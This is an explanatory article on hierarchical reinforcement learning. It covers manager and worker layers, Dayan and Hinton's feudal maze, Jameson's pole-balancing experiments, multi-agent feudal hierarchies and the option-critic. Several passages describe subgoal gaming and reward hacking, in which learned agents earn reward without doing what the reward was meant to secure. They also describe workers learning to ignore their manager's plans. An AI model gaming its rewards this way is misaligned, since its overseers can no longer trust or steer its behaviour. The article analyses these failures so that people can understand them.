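# Feudal and Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning: Does a Slow Manager Control a Fast Learned Worker?

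## How a slow manager and a fast worker learn together

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the program into layers that run at different speeds. In the usual two-layer version, the upper layer, called the manager, chooses a subgoal every several steps, and the lower layer, called the worker, chooses an action at every step. The idea goes back at least to the early 1990s, when Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton described a maze-solving system whose workers earned rewards only for obeying their managers.

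The manager and the worker are both learned, so nothing guarantees that the worker follows the manager's subgoals, or that following them helps with the task.

### States, rewards and values

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation (for a robot, perhaps its position and joint angles). It picks an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. If the state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next, this setup is a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model.

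Training aims to increase the return, which is the total reward over the long run with later rewards counting for less. The return from a given moment is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the average return when the agent starts there and follows its policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the average return when the agent takes that action in that state and follows its policy afterwards.

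Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five cells in a column. The agent can move up or down, and the run ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell brings a reward of 1, and every other move brings 0. With γ = 0.9 and optimal play, moving down has a Q-value of 1 in the cell just above the goal, 0.9 in the central cell and 0.81 in the cell above that. Moving up from the central cell has a Q-value of only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because the agent then has to come back. With γ = 0, only the move into the bottom cell has any value. With γ = 1, the detour does not reduce the return, so both moves from the central cell have a Q-value of 1 and the agent cannot use the Q-values to choose between them.

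An agent seldom has the true Q-values and must estimate them. The best-known method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one that uses the observed reward.

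### The two-speed loop

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot with the loop described below. *S3* (2026), a recent method for choosing stable subgoals, uses almost the same loop.

1. The manager reads the state s and outputs a subgoal g, for instance a change in the robot's position.
2. At each of the next c steps the worker reads the current state and the subgoal and outputs an action, such as a set of forces at the joints. The environment yields the task reward and a new state.
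3. A fixed formula gives the worker a second reward, the subgoal reward. In the 2018 system this is minus the distance between the state just reached and the target state.
4. After c steps the manager reads the "landing state", the one the worker has in fact reached, and chooses again.

The horizon c is the number of steps between the manager's decisions. In a 100-step episode with c = 10, the manager decides at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on, so it makes ten decisions while the worker makes 100. A reward at the very end comes nine decisions after the manager's first choice, but 99 actions after the worker's first move. This shorter chain is a large part of the hierarchy's appeal, because it should make it easier to work out which choice deserved the credit. Any gain would be in how fast and how reliably the system learns, since the hierarchy does not make any new behaviour possible. *Why Does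 Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a single policy that decides at every step can already be optimal in a Markov decision process.

Managers direct workers in three main ways. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), the manager picks an option, which is a sub-policy with a set of states where it may start and a termination function. The termination function gives the probability in each state that the option ends and control returns to the manager. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the manager sets a direction in which the network's representation of the state should move over the next c steps. In the 2018 system, the manager sets a state for the worker to reach.

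### The manager's update

The manager has Q-values of its own, for pairs of a state and a subgoal. Suppose that it chooses g in state s, that the next c steps bring the task rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and that the worker lands in s′. The manager first adds up the discounted rewards of the stretch. With c = 10 the sum is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ⁹r₁₀

It then makes the same kind of correction as before, with one change:

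Q(s, g) ← Q(s, g) + α[R + γᶜ max Q(s′, g′) − Q(s, g)]

The first c rewards make up R. The rest of the return starts from s′, c steps later, so it is multiplied by γᶜ. With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, this factor is about 0.904. Options may last a varying number of steps k, so Sutton and colleagues use γᵏ instead.

Working systems often take a shortcut and discount once per manager decision instead of once per step. In their 2019 experiments, Nachum and colleagues added up the c rewards without discounting them and multiplied what followed by a single γ. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight at 0.99 per decision, against 37 per cent at 0.99 per step. This makes the manager more far-sighted than the worker. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* explicitly recommends this arrangement, which allows the worker to be greedy while the manager considers distant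 rewards.

A semi-Markov decision process is a decision process whose actions can last for several steps, possibly a varying number. Sutton and colleagues proved that any Markov decision process, together with any fixed set of options that each run to their end, forms one. The definition requires states, actions and, for each state-action pair, an expected discounted reward and a well-defined joint distribution of the next state and the time taken to reach it. The combined process keeps the original states and uses the options as actions. The environment and each option's policy and ending rule determine the rewards and the joint distributions. A worker that follows each subgoal for c steps also fits this definition, with each subgoal as an action of length c. Under conditions much like those for ordinary Q-learning, the manager's estimates then converge to the right values.

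But the theorem requires fixed options, and a worker's behaviour changes during training. Early on, the worker may stumble and move only half a metre when given the subgoal "three metres east". A million steps later, the same subgoal produces a brisk walk. The manager's stored experience of that subgoal is now wrong, although the environment has not changed. Nachum and colleagues describe this as a non-stationary problem for the manager, and much of the engineering in later systems tries to limit it.

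A second problem remains even after the worker has stopped changing. The manager's record of a stretch contains s, g, R and s′, so the manager learns how much reward follows when it issues g, regardless of whether the worker reaches g. If a worker reliably walked north on receiving "east", the manager would learn to issue "east" whenever going north led to the most reward. The agent could then score very well on the task even though its subgoals didn't mean what they appear to mean.

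### A learned worker in place of a tracking loop

Control engineers have long built machines in layers that run at different rates. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes the common pattern as slow decision making at the top, a planner that generates trajectories at a moderate rate, and a fast feedback controller that tracks them. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a simpler example, in which a learning agent sets the target temperature and stirring rate for a vat of bacteria, and lower-level control systems drive the heating elements and motors to reach those targets.

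A manager and a worker also form a multi-rate control system, but one in which both layers learn. *Coordinating Planning and Tracking in Layered Control Policies via Actor-Critic Learning* (2024) takes the same approach in control engineering, training the tracking controller along with the planner, whereas earlier work took the controller as given.

In the vat, an engineer might set the heater's power in proportion to the gap between the target temperature and the measured one. The target appears in the formula, so the engineer knows without an experiment that changing it will change the power, and in which direction, though the heater may be too weak or the target a poor choice for the bacteria. With a good enough model of the machine, an engineer can even prove a limit on the tracking error, as *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) does.

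A learned worker has no such formula. Its neural network receives the subgoal as a few extra numbers alongside the state, and training determines how much those numbers affect its actions. If the worker can get its reward without using them, training gives it no incentive to use them.

How likely the worker is to ignore the subgoal depends on what it is rewarded for. In *MGHRL* (2019), a method for simulated robot arms, the worker receives 0 when the gripper comes within a set distance of the subgoal and −1 otherwise, whether or not the task succeeds. Ignoring the subgoal therefore usually lowers its reward. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the worker receives the task reward plus a weighted subgoal reward, so it can earn some reward without following the subgoal. The options that Nachum and colleagues tested in 2019 trained on task reward alone. Even a worker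 rewarded only for reaching subgoals can do well without using the subgoal input if the manager nearly always issues the same subgoal in the same state, because the worker can then infer the subgoal from the state.

### Three tests for a worker

"Does the manager control the worker?" is really three questions, and they need different measurements.

**Goal dependence** is the degree to which changing the subgoal, with all else fixed, changes the worker's actions. One can measure it by giving the worker two different subgoals in the same state and comparing its actions. Ordinary run logs are a poor substitute for this test because the subgoal and the state change together in them.

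**Goal attainment** is whether the worker reaches the subgoal it received. It is measured either as the distance between the state the worker reaches and the subgoal or, as in *MGHRL*, by whether the two are within a threshold of each other.

**Service to the task** is whether meeting a subgoal brings the task reward that the manager, from past experience, expected when it chose that subgoal. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes training signals that separate this from reaching the subgoal. The choice of a goal state earns credit if that state contributes to completing the task. The lower policy earns credit when the agent reaches that state, and neither signal is a check on the other.

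A dispatcher at a delivery firm might radio a van driver the next customer's address every half hour, so that the customer gets a parcel.

- One driver sets off for whatever address comes over the radio, but today a bridge is closed and the van never arrives. The customer was at home and the parcel was on board, so arriving would have done the job. This driver passes on dependence and on service, and fails on attainment.
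- Another driver keeps the radio switched off and drives the same round every day. The addresses happen to lie on that round, and the parcels arrive. Attainment and service are perfect and dependence is nil. Nothing in the delivery records gives this away until the dispatcher sends an address from another part of town.
- A third driver follows the radio and reaches the right door, but the depot never loaded the parcel. Dependence and attainment are fine. Service fails, and the driver could have done nothing about it.

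### Subgoal gaming

Suppose the firm now pays a bonus each time the van's satellite tracker comes within 50 metres of the address. A driver could collect every bonus by driving past the door without delivering anything. This is subgoal gaming, which means earning high subgoal reward without achieving what the subgoal was meant to secure. The term doesn't imply that a learned worker is cunning. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and if the reward formula leaves out part of what mattered, behaviour that skips that part scores just as well.

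Gaming differs from ignoring the subgoal, because the speeding driver goes to every destination given over the radio and would pass the test of dependence. It also differs from trying and failing, because the driver at the closed bridge gets no bonus. Gaming produces high subgoal reward with a poor result, but so does the case of the empty van. The difference is whether the worker had another way of meeting the subgoal that would have secured the result. The speeding driver could have stopped, but the driver with the empty van had no such alternative, so the fault there lay in the choice of subgoal or in the depot.

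Researchers have long worried about this general problem, which the wider field calls reward hacking. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns reward for contact with the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. Sutton and Barto warn in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. They advise rewarding only the real goal. Hierarchical methods deliberately go against this advice, and they have a decent reason, since the real reward in a hard task may come so rarely that a worker would learn nothing from it. Nachum and colleagues say one advantage of their distance formula is that it gives the worker a useful signal from the start, before the task reward offers any guidance.

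A worker can game a subgoal even when the task score is good. If little task reward follows, the manager's Q-value for that subgoal falls, the manager shifts to others that happen to work better, and the score may recover completely. That may be enough for someone who only wants the task done, but not for someone who reads the subgoals to predict what the machine will do. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of reading among the attractions of hierarchy, because a person can follow and correct subgoals such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" far more easily than a stream of joint forces. But the person can trust "reach the stairs" only if the worker then goes to the stairs, and can correct it only if a different subgoal would send the worker somewhere else.

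## Dayan and Hinton's maze: workers rewarded only for obeying

Feudal reinforcement learning takes its name from a system that learns to reach a goal in a maze. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) modelled the system on a fiefdom, where each lord has absolute power over those directly below and answers to a lord above. The system has several layers, and each layer between the top and bottom works for the one above it and manages the one below.

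### From the whole maze to a single step

Dayan and Hinton explain the system using an 8-by-8 grid with a U-shaped barrier and a goal whose position the agent has to discover. They divide the grid into quarters, each quarter into four blocks and each block into four squares. One manager is in charge of the whole maze, one of each quarter and one of each block, for a total of 21 managers.

The system uses five commands. N, S, E and W mean "move to the neighbouring area in that direction", and * means "search for the goal inside the current area". The manager of a block uses only the four moves, because a single square has no inside to search. The manager of the whole maze has a standing order to search all of it.

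Each manager keeps a table of Q-values indexed by which of the four parts of the manager's area the agent occupies, the command the manager has received from above, and the command it might give next. The manager therefore stores what it learns under "South" separately from what it learns under "East", even when the agent is in the same place. The Q-values estimate the length of a path, so lower is better.

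Suppose the goal is in the south-east quarter and the agent is in the north-west one. More exactly, it is in that quarter's south-east block, on the block's north-west square. One possible chain of commands is this:

| Manager of | Command received | Where it sees the agent | Command given |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole maze | * | north-west quarter | S |
| the north-west quarter | S | its south-east block | S |
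| that block | S | its north-west square | S, a single step |

The quarter's manager can satisfy its order by getting the agent into either of the two blocks just across the southern border, and its Q-values estimate the distance to them. The first step south leaves the agent inside the same block, so only the block's manager chooses again. A second step south takes the agent out of both the block and the quarter, which fulfils all the orders together. The top manager's state is now the south-west quarter, and it might order E, then * once the agent is in the quarter with the goal.

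A command lasts until the agent changes area at that level or a time limit runs out, so the system has no fixed horizon c. Managers pick commands partly at random, favouring those with better Q-values, so that they keep trying alternatives.

### Reward hiding and information hiding

Reward hiding is the rule that a manager must reward its worker for carrying out the manager's command, whether or not this helps the manager satisfy the command it was given. A worker that fails to carry out its command earns nothing, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's goal, but one that succeeds earns the reward even if the command was a mistake.

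Dayan and Hinton chose this rule because a worker can learn to go south when told to even before the agent has ever found the goal, and this skill will be useful later, when the managers have better orders to give. Murphy's textbook summarizes the principle as "only the top manager sees the reward from the environment". In the maze, the rule also holds between the layers, since a block's manager gets no reward when the quarter's manager succeeds.

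Under information hiding, a manager receives the agent's position only at the level of detail at which it gives commands. A worker has no access to the task its manager was given, and a manager's superior has no access to the commands that manager used. A manager still needs information about when its command counts as satisfied and some measure of the cost of satisfying it.

The commands have no meaning to the workers at first. Dayan and Hinton write that, after learning, a command's meaning to the layer that receives it is how it influences that layer's own choices. This is close to the goal dependence described in the first section. A worker that made the same choices under "South" and "East" would not have learned any difference between them, and under reward hiding it would miss rewards, because the same step can't satisfy both commands.

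### Learning only from obedient workers

The 1992 system differs from the ordinary manager's update in how a manager learns which commands are worth giving. After each step, the program finds the levels at which the agent has changed area. At each such level, it updates the Q-value with the length of the path at that level, but only if the transitions at all lower levels were the ones ordered. Dayan and Hinton say that managers should learn only from the "honest labour" of those below.

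In the table's example, the top manager and the quarter's manager have both ordered S, but the block's manager tries two steps east and the agent ends up in the north-east quarter. If the top manager learned from this, it would record the north-east quarter as a place where "South" leads. If the goal were near there, "South" would get a better Q-value even though the agent hadn't gone south. Repeated often enough, such accidents could leave the top manager issuing "South" to get the agent east. The rule discards this experience, so that the Q-value of "South" describes what happens when the agent goes south.

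The drawback is that upper managers learn little until the lower ones obey. Dayan and Hinton observed that learning at first ran entirely from the bottom up. Later the top levels caught up and guided the rest, helped by having very few coarse states to learn about. The Q-values also describe what happens when the worker obeys, not how often it does. The system needs the time limit because some orders are impossible, such as a search for the goal in the wrong region.

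Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, handle an unreliable worker differently. Their two-level system keeps all the experience, but the manager's updates shrink faster than the worker's during training. The worker can therefore learn as if the manager were almost fixed, while the manager learns as if the worker had almost settled. They prove that both sets of Q-values converge, given finitely many states, enough exploration and a few conditions on the policies. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes an earlier convergence proof by Diogo Carvalho, Francisco Melo and Pedro Santos.

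But convergence and stability don't ensure that the worker obeys the manager. Manenti and Iannelli's theorem holds for any bounded worker reward, including one that doesn't depend on the subgoal. It guarantees only that each level ends up maximizing its own reward, given what the other does.

### The 32 by 32 maze

Dayan and Hinton compared their system with standard one-step Q-learning, which has no hierarchy, in a similar maze of 32 by 32 squares. They measured the average number of steps to the goal from all possible test positions as training went on. The feudal system was slower at first but then learned much faster than Q-learning.

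Dayan and Hinton attributed the slow start to wasted actions. Many early moves did not carry out any higher command, and the managers had to learn not to order impossible moves or searches in the wrong place. The later speed came from exploration, because once a high-level manager favoured a region, it could send the agent straight there instead of leaving it to explore every square on the way. Tests on mazes of other sizes suggested that the more complex the task, the sooner this advantage outweighed the early waste.

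When Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal, the feudal system again started slowly, because it kept searching in the old place, and again did better than the flat learner once it stopped searching there. Its lower levels had already learned how to get around the maze, whereas a flat learner has learned only how to reach one target. The lower levels could even carry out moves that had played no part in reaching the original goal, such as going east from the north-west quarter.

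This is good evidence that the workers responded to their commands, though Dayan and Hinton did not test it directly by changing the command while keeping the position fixed. The size of the speed advantage is less certain, because they show learning curves without giving step counts in the text and warn that they made little effort to tune either system.

Manenti and Iannelli ran a modern version of the moved-goal test in a small grid world. An agent already trained on one goal learned a second goal, in a different room, in about 6,816 episodes, roughly 21 per cent fewer than the 8,620 or so needed by an agent that started from scratch. During retraining, the first agent's worker stuck to its best-known actions while the manager explored. Both agents were hierarchical, so the test shows that an experienced worker helps a manager with a new task, but not that the hierarchy beats a flat learner.

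### Worse routes, useless skills and coarse states

Dayan and Hinton list several weaknesses of their design. Most visibly, dividing the maze produces some bad routes. For example, at one square on the southern edge of the north-west quarter, the trained agent goes north although south would be better.

Reward hiding can cause such detours even when every worker does its job perfectly. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) gives the example of a room with two exits. A worker told to leave the room takes the nearer exit, although the other may be closer to the final destination. The later literature calls a policy recursively optimal if each part is the best possible given the parts below it (*State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*). Such a policy can still take a longer route than necessary. The order "South" in the maze has the same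 defect because it doesn't distinguish between the two blocks across the border. A designer could tell the worker the final destination, but then it would have to learn a separate way out for every destination. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes this as a trade-off, because methods that let many tasks share a simple skill can learn only recursively optimal policies.

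A second weakness is that every worker must learn to carry out every command its manager might give, including useless ones. A full set of tables for the 8 by 8 grid has 1,700 entries, while a flat learner with four moves in each of 64 squares needs 256. For a single fixed goal, much of that extra learning is wasted. Dayan and Hinton therefore expected the design to be more useful when the tasks can change.

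Dayan and Hinton also admit that a worker that was told the higher task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. For example, a block's manager that knew the goal lay just to the east could ignore an order from above to go south. But giving every worker the whole chain of tasks would leave each one with a problem as large as the original, which would defeat the purpose of the hierarchy.

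Dayan and Hinton's most serious concern is the coarse states. The top manager sees only "north-west quarter". If a wall runs through that quarter, the result of ordering "South" may depend on which side of the wall the agent is on, which the manager can't see. Its problem is then no longer a Markov decision process, and they say this can make it insoluble. The theorem about options in the first section avoids this difficulty because its manager sees the original states, as does Manenti and Iannelli's. Dayan and Hinton suggested combining their system with Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson's method, which detects such cases and switches to a finer grid.

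### What happened when a worker got the task reward

John Jameson worked independently on a similar idea, and he directly compared rewarding a worker for obedience with rewarding it for the task. Dayan and Hinton cite the work as a 1992 paper, but the manuscript is older. Jameson (1990), in *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, used a simulated cart that must balance an upright pole without running off either end of its track. The pole needs frequent corrections, but the cart drifts slowly, so a controller that reacts 50 times a second has to look many steps ahead to keep the cart centred.

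Jameson's manager chose a target angle for the pole once every 40 worker steps, or every 0.8 seconds. The worker set the force on the cart and received a penalty equal to the squared difference between the target angle and the actual one. It first practised on random targets, so it could not guess the target from the state. The manager then learned to choose angles that kept the cart near the centre. Nine of ten runs succeeded, compared with six of 30 for a single-level controller. Average training steps were similar, at about 300,000 and 360,000, so the gain was mainly in reliability.

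He then gave the worker the same reward as the manager. Given enough time, the manager's plans hardly affected the worker's actions. In his words, "the plans became disturbances to be rejected". The worker could earn its reward by balancing the pole, and the changing plans had no bearing on that reward and only interfered with that task.

Jameson tried to restore the manager's influence without specifying what its plans should mean. He added a training term that pushed the worker's forecast of future reward to depend on the plan. The worker began to respond, often with a quick shift of the pole followed by a smooth return, but only five of 15 runs solved the task. Its responses often covered too few of the cart's possible positions and movements to be useful to the manager. The new term restored goal dependence but didn't ensure that it served the task, whereas the earlier penalty for missing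 a target angle had given the manager control it could use.

### Separate agents under one manager

Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, extended reward hiding to groups of agents that act at the same time and see different things. In their first task, a "speaker" sees which coloured landmark is the target but can't move, while a "listener" can move and sees the landmarks but doesn't know which is the target. The usual approach gives both agents the same reward, based on the listener's distance from the target. Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker the manager and gave the task reward only to it. The speaker names a landmark in each message, and the listener's reward depends on its distance from that landmark, even if it isn't the target.

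They compared this with two methods that use a shared reward. DDPG trains each agent separately, while MADDPG gives the training program access to what all the agents see and do. The table shows the average reward per episode at the end of training, where values closer to zero are better. The last column is for agents that head for the middle of the landmarks.

| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG | Middle |
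|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With three landmarks, MADDPG did slightly better than the feudal method and converged in fewer than half as many training episodes. The feudal method's advantage appeared as the number of landmarks or listeners grew. With ten listeners, neither shared-reward method did better than a policy of heading for the middle.

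The order of learning matched Dayan and Hinton's 1992 reasoning. The listener first learned to go where the speaker sent it, while the speaker was still choosing landmarks more or less at random. The speaker then learned to name the right landmark, and eventually did so every time.

In a second task, three listeners had to cover three targets among six landmarks without bumping into each other. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as the MADDPG team, which had over four times as many collisions. In another test, one listener was lighter and faster than the others, and two targets were nearby while the third was far away. The manager always sent the fast listener to the distant target. Ahilan and Dayan acknowledge that reward hiding was incomplete here, because the listeners received the collision penalties directly.

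These results don't isolate the effect of hiding the reward. The feudal listener trained for 10,000 episodes before the speaker began to learn, and the speaker had to repeat each message for eight of an episode's 25 steps. With 12 landmarks and no repeats, the feudal method did only about as well as MADDPG, though repeats didn't help MADDPG. The designers had also fixed which message stood for which landmark, while the agents with a shared reward had to work out their own code. Ahilan and Dayan add the condition that the manager must have "an adequate set of subgoals" to choose from. Their first task fully meets this condition, since the right answer is always a landmark the speaker can name.

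### The manager's remaining problem

Ahilan and Dayan describe the manager's job as a principal-agent problem. In economics, this is the problem of a principal who relies on an agent with different interests, and must set the agent's pay so that the agent's self-interest produces the result the principal wants. They illustrate it with a game in which two players each choose A or B, and both score only if their choices differ. Without a leader, they may well choose the same letter. If one becomes the manager and announces that the other will earn a reward for A, the other chooses A, and the manager can safely choose B.

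The feudal version is an easy case of this problem, because a worker usually has no interests apart from the reward its manager sets, and the manager loses nothing by giving that reward. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a harder case, in which the agent's actions have costs. In its example, one action costs the agent 0.8 and produces the outcome the principal wants 90 per cent of the time, while the other is free and produces it 10 per cent of the time. In a single round, the principal has to offer at least 1 for the good outcome to make the costly action worthwhile for the agent. The collision penalties in Ahilan and Dayan's second task are a small step towards this case, since a listener might have to risk a collision to reach its landmark.

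Reward hiding gives a worker an incentive to satisfy its subgoal exactly as specified, and makes it learn different behaviour for different subgoals. The worker must still be capable of reaching them. The manager must learn from the task reward whether reaching them helps, and it can choose only among subgoals the designer has provided. If none of them expresses a distinction that matters, such as which of two exits to take, the manager cannot communicate it even to a perfectly obedient worker.

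Hiding the reward completely may also slow learning. Manenti and Iannelli found that their system converged faster when they added some task reward to the worker's subgoal reward, and *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar mixture. Both keep the subgoal reward, which Jameson's unsuccessful arrangement left out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) reports a similar problem with removing the workers' own rewards. With only the shared reward left, the workers' rewards did not clearly reflect their own contributions to the result.

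Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that designers must create the lower layers' rewards by hand and may get them wrong. They reward each worker according to the manager's advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was after the manager's choice than had been predicted. They argue mathematically that this keeps every layer's reward aligned with the task. But this reward doesn't directly compare what the worker did with its subgoal, so a worker can earn it by helping with the task in a way that the subgoal didn't specify.

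## The option-critic: what happens when sub-policies and their endings are learned

Jameson's cart experiment showed that a worker with the manager's reward can learn to ignore the manager's plans. The option-critic (2016) gives the whole hierarchy that reward. Its manager chooses among several options instead of setting subgoals, and the task reward trains both what each option does and when it returns control to the manager.

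The manager therefore instructs the worker only by choosing an option, so the worker has no target state to reach. Goal dependence can still be defined as whether a different option would act differently in the same state.

### What an option is

Sutton and colleagues define an option as a start set I, a policy π and a termination function β. For the option "open the door", the start set might be all states with a door. The policy would reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and β would be 1 once the door is open. An ordinary action also counts as an option, one that always ends after a single step.

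The semi-Markov update from the first section waits for the option to end before it changes the manager's Q-values. Sutton and colleagues also gave a method that learns after every step. If option o is running and an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the method moves Q(s, o) towards r + γU(s′, o), where

U(s′, o) = (1 − β) Q(s′, o) + β max Q(s′, o′)

Here β is the option's termination probability in s′. With probability 1 − β the option continues, and with probability β the manager picks the best available option. A single step can update every option that would have chosen the same action, including options that were not running.

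Sutton and colleagues made the options by hand in their 1999 experiments. In a grid of four rooms, each room had two options, one leading to each of its doorways. With the goal in a doorway, two rounds of planning with these options gave every cell an accurate value, whereas two rounds with single actions reached only the cells within two steps of the goal. With the goal in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task. They also showed how an agent could learn such options by giving each one a value of 1 for ending in its own doorway and 0 for ending elsewhere, though a person still had to name the doorways as subgoals.

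### Training the endings on the task reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) uses no subgoals. The designer specifies only the number of options, and each option may start in any state. The policy gradient method then adjusts the options' policies and termination functions in small steps that should each increase the task return.

For an option's policy, this means making an action more likely if it leads to a higher return while that option is running. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal rewards, which do not reflect how a change in one option affects the rest of the task; in reward hiding, that omission is deliberate.

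The rule for endings follows from the formula for U. Let V(s′) be the average return when the manager chooses afresh in s′. The value of arriving there with option o running is

U(s′, o) = (1 − β) Q(s′, o) + β V(s′)

Rearranging gives

U(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − β [Q(s′, o) − V(s′)]

The term in square brackets is the advantage of the running option over a fresh choice. If β rises slightly in this state, the return changes by minus the advantage times the rise. A negative advantage therefore makes ending more likely, and a positive one makes it less likely. The full theorem adds up this effect over all the states and options the agent passes through, with less weight on later ones. For a parameter ϑ of the termination function, the resulting update is

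ϑ ← ϑ − α (∂β/∂ϑ) [Q(s′, o) − V(s′)]

If the manager always picks the best option, V is the largest of the Q-values. The running option's Q-value is one of these, so the option's advantage is zero or negative. The update therefore either raises the chance that the option ends or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that in some state option 1 has a Q-value of 0.80 and option 2 has 0.78. Option 2 is running and has a termination probability of 0.5, so U is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.79. Raising the termination probability to 0.6 would increase U to 0.792, so the update increases the probability. If option 1 is running instead, its advantage is zero and its termination probability does not change.

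Now suppose a few lucky episodes raise the estimate for option 2 to 0.81. Option 1 is now 0.01 behind, so its termination probability starts to rise, but option 2's does not come back down. Each time the estimates switch order, the option that falls behind becomes more likely to end, and no update reverses this. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that noise in the estimates is enough to make another option look better.

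Exploration weakens this effect slightly. If the manager chooses at random one time in ten, it picks option 1 in the original example 95 per cent of the time, and V is 0.799 instead of 0.80. Option 1 now has a positive advantage of 0.001, so its termination probability can fall. But option 2's advantage is −0.019, so the push towards ending it is 19 times as strong as the push towards continuing option 1. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which applies the option-critic to networks that switch between specialized parts, also defines V as the expected value of a new choice.

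The early results were encouraging. Bacon and colleagues trained agents in the four-rooms grid for 1,000 episodes and then moved the goal. Across 350 runs, the option-critic recovered faster than two methods without options. Options became more likely to end near doorways, although no one had programmed the agent to treat doorways as important. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included moving up and the other for sequences that included moving down. With eight options, the option-critic beat an earlier deep Q-learning system on three of four Atari games.

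### Two kinds of collapse

Bacon and colleagues had already noticed that options tended to get shorter during training. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in *When Waiting is not an Option* that the average termination probability in Atari games quickly rose to 100 per cent unless something counteracted it, so that every option lasted a single step.

After this kind of collapse, the manager is still in control but no longer slow, because it decides at every step. Each option amounts to one suggested action per state. The choice of option may still change what the agent does, but an observer can't use it to predict what the agent will do two steps later.

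The opposite collapse occurs when an option's termination probability falls to zero everywhere. The manager then chooses once and never regains control, so one option does the whole task, even if the others would behave quite differently. Harutyunyan and colleagues saw termination probabilities settle at both extremes, constant zero and constant one, in option-critic agents that were penalized for switching.

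Neither collapse necessarily lowers the task score. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options trained on the return tend to disappear in the long run, since an agent can act optimally without them. A single option also suffices if its policy is good enough. The task reward alone therefore doesn't favour keeping a division of labour between the layers.

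### What the remedies fix by hand

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinkage in their Atari experiments by adding 0.01 to every advantage. Harb and colleagues justified this kind of correction on the grounds that choosing a new option takes computation, while continuing the old one takes almost none. They penalised the agent by a deliberation cost η whenever an option ended. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this is η for a one-step option but only about 0.11η for an option with a 90 per cent chance of continuing.

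The termination update adds η to the advantage. In the example without exploration, setting η to 0.03 raises option 2's advantage from −0.02 to +0.01, so option 2 keeps running although option 1 is slightly better. The manager takes over only if the gain from switching exceeds η.

In Amidar, a maze-like Atari game, an agent with a deliberation cost kept the same option for long stretches and ended it at certain intersections. The table shows final scores for a version that counts only the immediate cost of switching.

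| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate cost helped in all four games, but the designer has to choose it. A suitable value depends on the size of the rewards, and Harb and colleagues expect games with many high rewards to need a larger one. The scores don't show that options beat a flat policy. A3C, a non-hierarchical method with a similar network, had published scores of 6,723 on Asterix, 552 on Breakout and 28,766 on Hero, although its test games started differently.

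Harutyunyan and colleagues' termination critic uses the task reward to train each option's policy but not its endings, which it trains to fall in a small, predictable set of states. They measure unpredictability as entropy, which is zero if an option always ends in the same cell and two bits if it ends in any of four cells with equal probability. A learned model predicts where the option will end, and training concentrates the endings in places the option often reaches.

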